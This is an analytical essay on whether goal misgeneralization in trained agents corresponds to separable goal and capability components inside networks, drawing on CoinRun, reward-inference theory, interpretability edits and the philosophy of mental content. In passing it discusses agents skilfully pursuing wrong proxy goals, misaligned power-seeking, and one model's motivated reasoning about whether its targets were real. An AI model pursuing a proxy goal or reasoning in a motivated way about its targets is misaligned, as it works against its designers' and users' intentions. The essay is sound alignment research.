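If researchers can change where an agent is heading without affecting how well it gets there, its goal and its skills must be at least partly separate inside the network. If they can't, "it has the wrong goal" may still summarise the agent's behaviour well, but it may not describe anything inside the agent.

The argument for a real division rests on four premises:

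1. Goal failures and capability failures have different causes and different dangers.
2. A trained network keeps its target separate from its knowledge of how the world works.
3. Researchers can work out which target the network has.
4. There is a fact about what the network's activations represent, so pursuing the wrong target is different from misperceiving the right one.

Even if all four are true, the network contains only its target, not the designers' intentions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Choosing the gem is a goal failure if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, but a success if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

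### Different causes and different dangers

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it has its own causes and creates its own problems. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

Experiments in CoinRun give some support to the idea that goals and capabilities have separate causes. Training on varied levels taught agents to get past obstacles, but they learned to go for the coin only when researchers also varied its position.

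But two failures with different causes can still involve the same part of a network, just as a virus and a bacterium can damage the same lung even though doctors treat them differently. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position could have left an agent with no reason to seek coins elsewhere and also unable to recognise them there. Varying the position would then correct both faults. The argument from danger gives engineers a good reason to distinguish the two failures, but it doesn't show that they involve separate parts, because it concerns what agents do and not how they work.

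### Agents with and without separate parts

Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent, PlaNet, that has a separate model for each, so an engineer could replace the reward model and keep the dynamics model.

Most of the agents in the earlier sections were not designed with separate parts for goals and capabilities, and a policy can work without them. For example, an agent could follow the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead, jump to the right; otherwise, step to the right." It would clear obstacles and reach the right-hand end of a level, but no line of the rule specifies a goal. To send the agent left, a programmer would have to change both instructions, including the one that contains its skill at jumping.

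Shah and colleagues could still say that this agent has a goal, because their definition doesn't require an internal one. They define a goal as a capability that a system shows without any tuning. If an agent runs to the wall by default, and a few examples would make it collect coins, then reaching the wall is a goal and collecting coins is only a capability. The two differ in whether the agent needs tuning to show them, and they could use the same parts of the network.

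Training can also produce parts that nobody designed. Ngo and colleagues describe a car-racing agent that learned to predict the results of its actions, although its training objective did not include prediction. They also mention work that found an internal objective, and a simple algorithm for optimising it, in transformers trained to model sequences. They consider it an open question how far ordinary policies plan towards internally represented goals.

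The Sokoban network is a partial example because it forms plans that researchers can read and edit, but they have not tested whether they can give it a new target and leave its planning intact. In the maze agent, even a single component is hard to classify as part of a goal or a capability. Channel 121 could be part of a pull towards the corner or part of a faulty route-finder. Some agents keep targets separate from knowledge by design, but this separation is unproven for most others.

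### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if a network has a target, that target cannot in general be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were considering an AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

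They describe an agent by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if

p(R) = π.

For example, a CoinRun agent with a coin on its left and the end wall on its right can go either way, and it goes right. At least four pairs of a goal and a capability would explain this choice.

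| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for right | Reward for left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty coin-seeker | Tries to get the highest reward but misjudges where the coin is | 0 | 1 |

The behavior is a goal failure if the agent is a rational planner and a capability failure if it is a faulty coin-seeker. An anti-rational agent wants to avoid going right but always acts against its preferences, while an indifferent agent has no preferences.

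More observations do not help, because each pair of planner and reward can be extended to fit whatever the agent does in other situations. The rational planner gets a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for any other, and the anti-rational planner gets the negative of that. The indifferent planner contains the agent's whole list of responses. A faulty coin-seeker can have a different misjudgement for each situation.

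Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference does not rule out the odd pairs when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

To construct the anti-rational planner, we start with any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour, reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. The behaviour is unchanged and the program grows by only a few instructions, so we can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite by preferring shorter programs.

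The argument for the indifferent planner has two steps. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. And anyone who has a program for the policy can make an indifferent planner by adding "ignore the reward and do this". Together, these give

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where c is a small constant. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and each conversion takes 20. The indifferent pair then needs at most 1,020 bits, while no pair that fits can need fewer than 980. Even if the shortest description of the policy is "find a route to the right-hand end", the indifferent planner can contain that whole description and still have a reward of zero.

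These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that gives their favourite pair a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that sensible descriptions of people are more complex than the odd ones. A sensible description has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument may apply less to a simple game-playing agent.

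People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, called *normative assumptions*, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone. The candidate goals in the agents-and-devices test, and its model of how an agent pursues them, are assumptions of this kind.

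### Does looking inside remove the ambiguity?

The proof is about policies, which specify only what an agent does in each situation. Two networks can have the same policy but different mechanisms, so examining their internals provides information that the proof does not cover.

Interventions are especially useful here because editing the stored rewards shows what the planner does with different reward functions, while watching the agent shows what it does with only one. Suppose the network in the example stores one number for "right" and one for "left", and researchers raise the "left" number well above the "right" one. If the agent now goes left, it picks the action with the higher number. If it still goes right, it may be picking the action with the lower number, which researchers can check by reversing the edit. If no change to the numbers affects what the agent does, it doesn't use them.

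This rules out many pairs, but two choices remain. One is whether to call the numbers rewards or penalties. A network that picks the higher number could be a rational agent that stores rewards, or an anti-rational agent that stores penalties and seeks the largest one. Both describe the same machine, so researchers cannot tell which is right by editing the network. They can reasonably assume, but not show, that a system is aiming for whatever it consistently selects.

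The other choice is where the planner begins. PlaNet's designers drew that boundary themselves, but in a single network, researchers could treat the activity at almost any layer as the reward and everything after it as the planner. They face this problem when distinguishing the rational agent in the table from the faulty coin-seeker. Both might contain activity that makes them move right, and researchers have to decide whether it represents a target or a mistaken belief about the coin.

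A natural rule for telling beliefs from goals is that only beliefs change with the evidence. Under this rule, if the network's activity changes when researchers move the coin, it represents a belief about the coin. The rule is useful but can fail when a goal influences a belief, as may have happened in Claude Mythos 5's motivated reasoning about whether its targets were real.

Access to internals therefore weakens the result but does not eliminate it, because researchers still need some assumptions. These are easier to test than the assumptions needed for behaviour alone. Pairs that fit the same policy predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they can predict different responses to an edit. If researchers divide a network into target and planner using one set of mazes, and the division correctly predicts the effects of edits in new mazes, they have good reason to keep using it.

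### The frog and the pellet

Deciding whether some activity represents a coin or a wall raises an older problem in the philosophy of mind. A frog darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond usually gets it a fly. It also snaps at a small dark pellet if someone rolls one past. The frog's brain may have signalled "fly" and been wrong, or it may have signalled "small dark moving thing" and been right.

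The simplest theory of content is that a signal represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this theory fails. If both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, the signal means "fly or pellet", so the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Four philosophers have proposed solutions, and they classify the frog's case differently.

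- **Fred Dretske** held that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating, where the function comes from natural selection or learning. But some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud without oxygen, and a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets might have the function of indicating safe mud, in which case they were wrong, or of indicating magnetic north, in which case they were right. Dretske's 1986 answer was that content is definite only if a creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A frog that can detect flies only by their look would have no definite error.
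- **Jerry Fodor** proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates this asymmetric dependency theory to 1987. A frog seems to respond to flies only because it responds to small dark moving things. If it stopped responding to such things, it would stop responding to flies, but it could stop responding to flies in particular and still snap at pellets. On this reading, the frog was right about the pellet.
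- **Ruth Millikan** looks at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped. The signal therefore means "frog food", and the frog was wrong about the pellet.
- **Karen Neander** looks at what the system that produces the signal evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutrition, so evolution could not have selected them for responding to it. The signal means something like "small, dark and moving", and the frog was right. It can still make mistakes, such as when a frog with brain damage snaps at its own limbs.

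Fodor objected to theories based on natural selection. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always occurred together, selection could not favour frogs that detected one over frogs that detected the other. The usual reply is that only one of two linked properties may have caused the selection. For example, hearts evolved because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog got fed by detecting small dark things, so both properties helped to cause the selection.

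The problem also affects goals. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures that evolved to enjoy the sight of red. Each morning they climb a hill to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators in the valley below. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will go to it. On Neander's theory, the kimu detect red correctly and go towards it, which looks like the pursuit of a proxy. On Millikan's theory, the signal that red triggers means "fewer snorf this way", so the kimu are trying to be safe and have made a fatal mistake.

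In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga reports a consensus among philosophers that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing, then offers another. Artiga rejects the answer that the signal represents everything that helped it survive selection, such as a small, dark, nutritious, non-poisonous fly, because it avoids ambiguity only by attributing a content that neither scientists nor common sense would accept.

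### The coin beside the wall

Suppose some activity in the CoinRun agent draws it towards the end wall, and training strengthened this activity because a coin was always there. When researchers move the coin, the activity still appears at the bare wall. If we treat training as a form of selection, the four theories lead to different diagnoses.

| Theory | What the activity at the bare wall means | Diagnosis |
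|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, because coin and wall always went together and the network has stopped learning | None |
| Fodor | "Wall", if the response to coins depends on the response to walls and not the reverse | Goal failure, but a capability failure if the dependence runs the other way |
| Millikan | "Coin", because following it paid off only when a coin was there | Capability failure, since it is a false alarm |
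| Neander | "Wall", if walls trigger it and coins do not | Goal failure |

The entry for Dretske draws on an objection by the philosopher Barry Loewer, who pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so its list of cues is then fixed. A network's list is also fixed once its weights stop changing. On Fodor's theory, researchers could look for an answer by removing the network's response to walls and checking whether its response to coins disappears too, then trying the reverse.

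Under Millikan's theory, many textbook goal failures would count as failures of perception, which is awkward for the study of such failures. Training strengthens a proxy because it leads to reward, so the theory tends to treat the proxy as a mistaken signal of whatever earned the reward.

All four theories are compatible with the same facts about which inputs trigger the activity and what happens if researchers suppress it, but they describe those facts differently. A description based on what triggers the activity is more useful for predicting what an agent will do next, since it implies that the agent will run to walls without coins. This is a reason to choose that description, but it doesn't show that anything in the network makes it the right one.

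### Bugs and features

Similar disputes arise over networks that only classify images. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Langosco and colleagues use these examples to show how hard it is to separate the two failures outside reinforcement learning. They cite a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on whether adversarial examples are "bugs" or "features".

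If adversarial examples are bugs, the network's perception has broken, which is a capability failure. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they are features, meaning the network is responding to patterns that do help predict the correct label in its training data, although people don't use them. On that view, the network is good at what its training rewarded, and the patterns are more like a proxy.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, describes a network that learned to classify photographs of tumours as malignant if they contained a ruler, because rulers and malignancy went together in its training images. The network can be described as very good at finding rulers, which suggests a wrong goal, or as very bad at finding cancer, which suggests a lack of skill. Hadshar argues that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead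 to a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues think that reinforcement learning makes the distinction between goals and capabilities clearer, because an agent's understanding of its environment is different from the reward. The distinction is easier to draw when an agent visibly keeps other skills, such as jumping over lava on its way past the coin. A classifier outputs only a label, so it has no other skills to show. But an agent that plays from images also has to classify what it sees, so the same ambiguity between goal and capability can arise inside the agent.

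### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to ask how consistent an AI system's errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much the results differ from each other. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and variance as behaviour that serves no stable goal. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

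In tests of 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, errors were less coherent when the models reasoned for longer, even across attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

This division does not match the one between goals and capabilities. Suppose a model passes a software test in a fraction m of its runs, and researchers score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The average squared error is then 1 − m, which splits into

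1 − m = (1 − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first term is bias² and the second is variance, so variance's share of the error is m. If the model passes the test 80% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.8. If it never passes, its error-incoherence is 0 and all of its error counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues used a measure of this kind for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, pooling the results over many tests. A model that always fails a test because it doesn't know how to fix the bug would therefore look like one that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

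KataGo's losses to ring attacks are similar, because a reliable misjudgement produces bias without a wrong goal. Conversely, an agent with two competing targets could reach the right one in some runs and the wrong one in others, which would add variance. Knowing whether errors are consistent still helps in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

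One experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears more directly on whether goals and skills are separate. They trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

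If so, aim and skill can improve at different rates, which is some evidence that they are distinct. But the researchers inferred this from where the networks ended up and did not look for a stored objective. A network that aimed at the right point but always stepped slightly too far in one direction would also have shown bias.

### Three positions

These arguments leave three main views of what the distinction corresponds to inside a network.

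| Position | What edits should do | What supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp division | Change the target or the skill, but never both | Agents such as PlaNet, with separate models | Most agents do not have these parts by design |
| A matter of degree | Mostly change one, with some effect on the other | Edits that partly redirected the maze agent | The edits may have changed a belief instead of a target |
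| A useful description with no internal counterpart | Fail to redirect the agent without also damaging its skills | Simple rules that act as if they had a goal | It does not explain why some edits redirect an agent that stays competent |

Hadshar's review reports several doubts that support the last position. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, told interviewers that the known examples showed behaviour generalising in an unintended way, and that the system might only be following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar wrote that researchers could observe what such systems do but not their inner workings. Researchers have since looked inside several of them but have not isolated a target as PlaNet's designers could.

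Hadshar also suggests that whether a system represents a goal internally may matter less than it seems. If a capable system consistently acts as if it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice either way. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but it does not help an engineer decide which part of a network to repair, or whether such a part exists.

The view that the distinction is a matter of degree can mean that an agent's goal can be partly wrong, or that goals and skills are only partly separate. Shah and colleagues found an example of a partly wrong goal. They trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters were nearly always present, so it was worth picking up shields first. In longer games, where the monsters eventually disappeared, the agent still collected too many shields and too few apples, but it did not always go for shields. Its behaviour was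 between the intended goal and the most extreme proxy. This shows that goals can vary by degree, but it does not show whether they are separate from skills.

The other meaning concerns how separate the parts are, and it fits the current evidence best. PlaNet is near one end of the range and the rule for jumping and stepping right is near the other, with most trained networks probably somewhere in between. Two networks that play the same game equally well could differ in how separate their parts are, so researchers would have to measure each one.

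Researchers could test whether goals and capabilities are separate by measuring how much an edit to one affects the other. Suppose an edit sends a warehouse robot to a new bay in 80% of runs, and its collision rate rises from 2% to 3%. Its target and its steering are then largely separate. If the collision rate rises to 40%, the edit has changed much more than the target. The researchers should also test the reverse by damaging the robot's steering and checking whether it still heads for the same bay. They would need to repeat both tests in unfamiliar warehouses, because two parts that seem separate in training could still interact when the environment changes.
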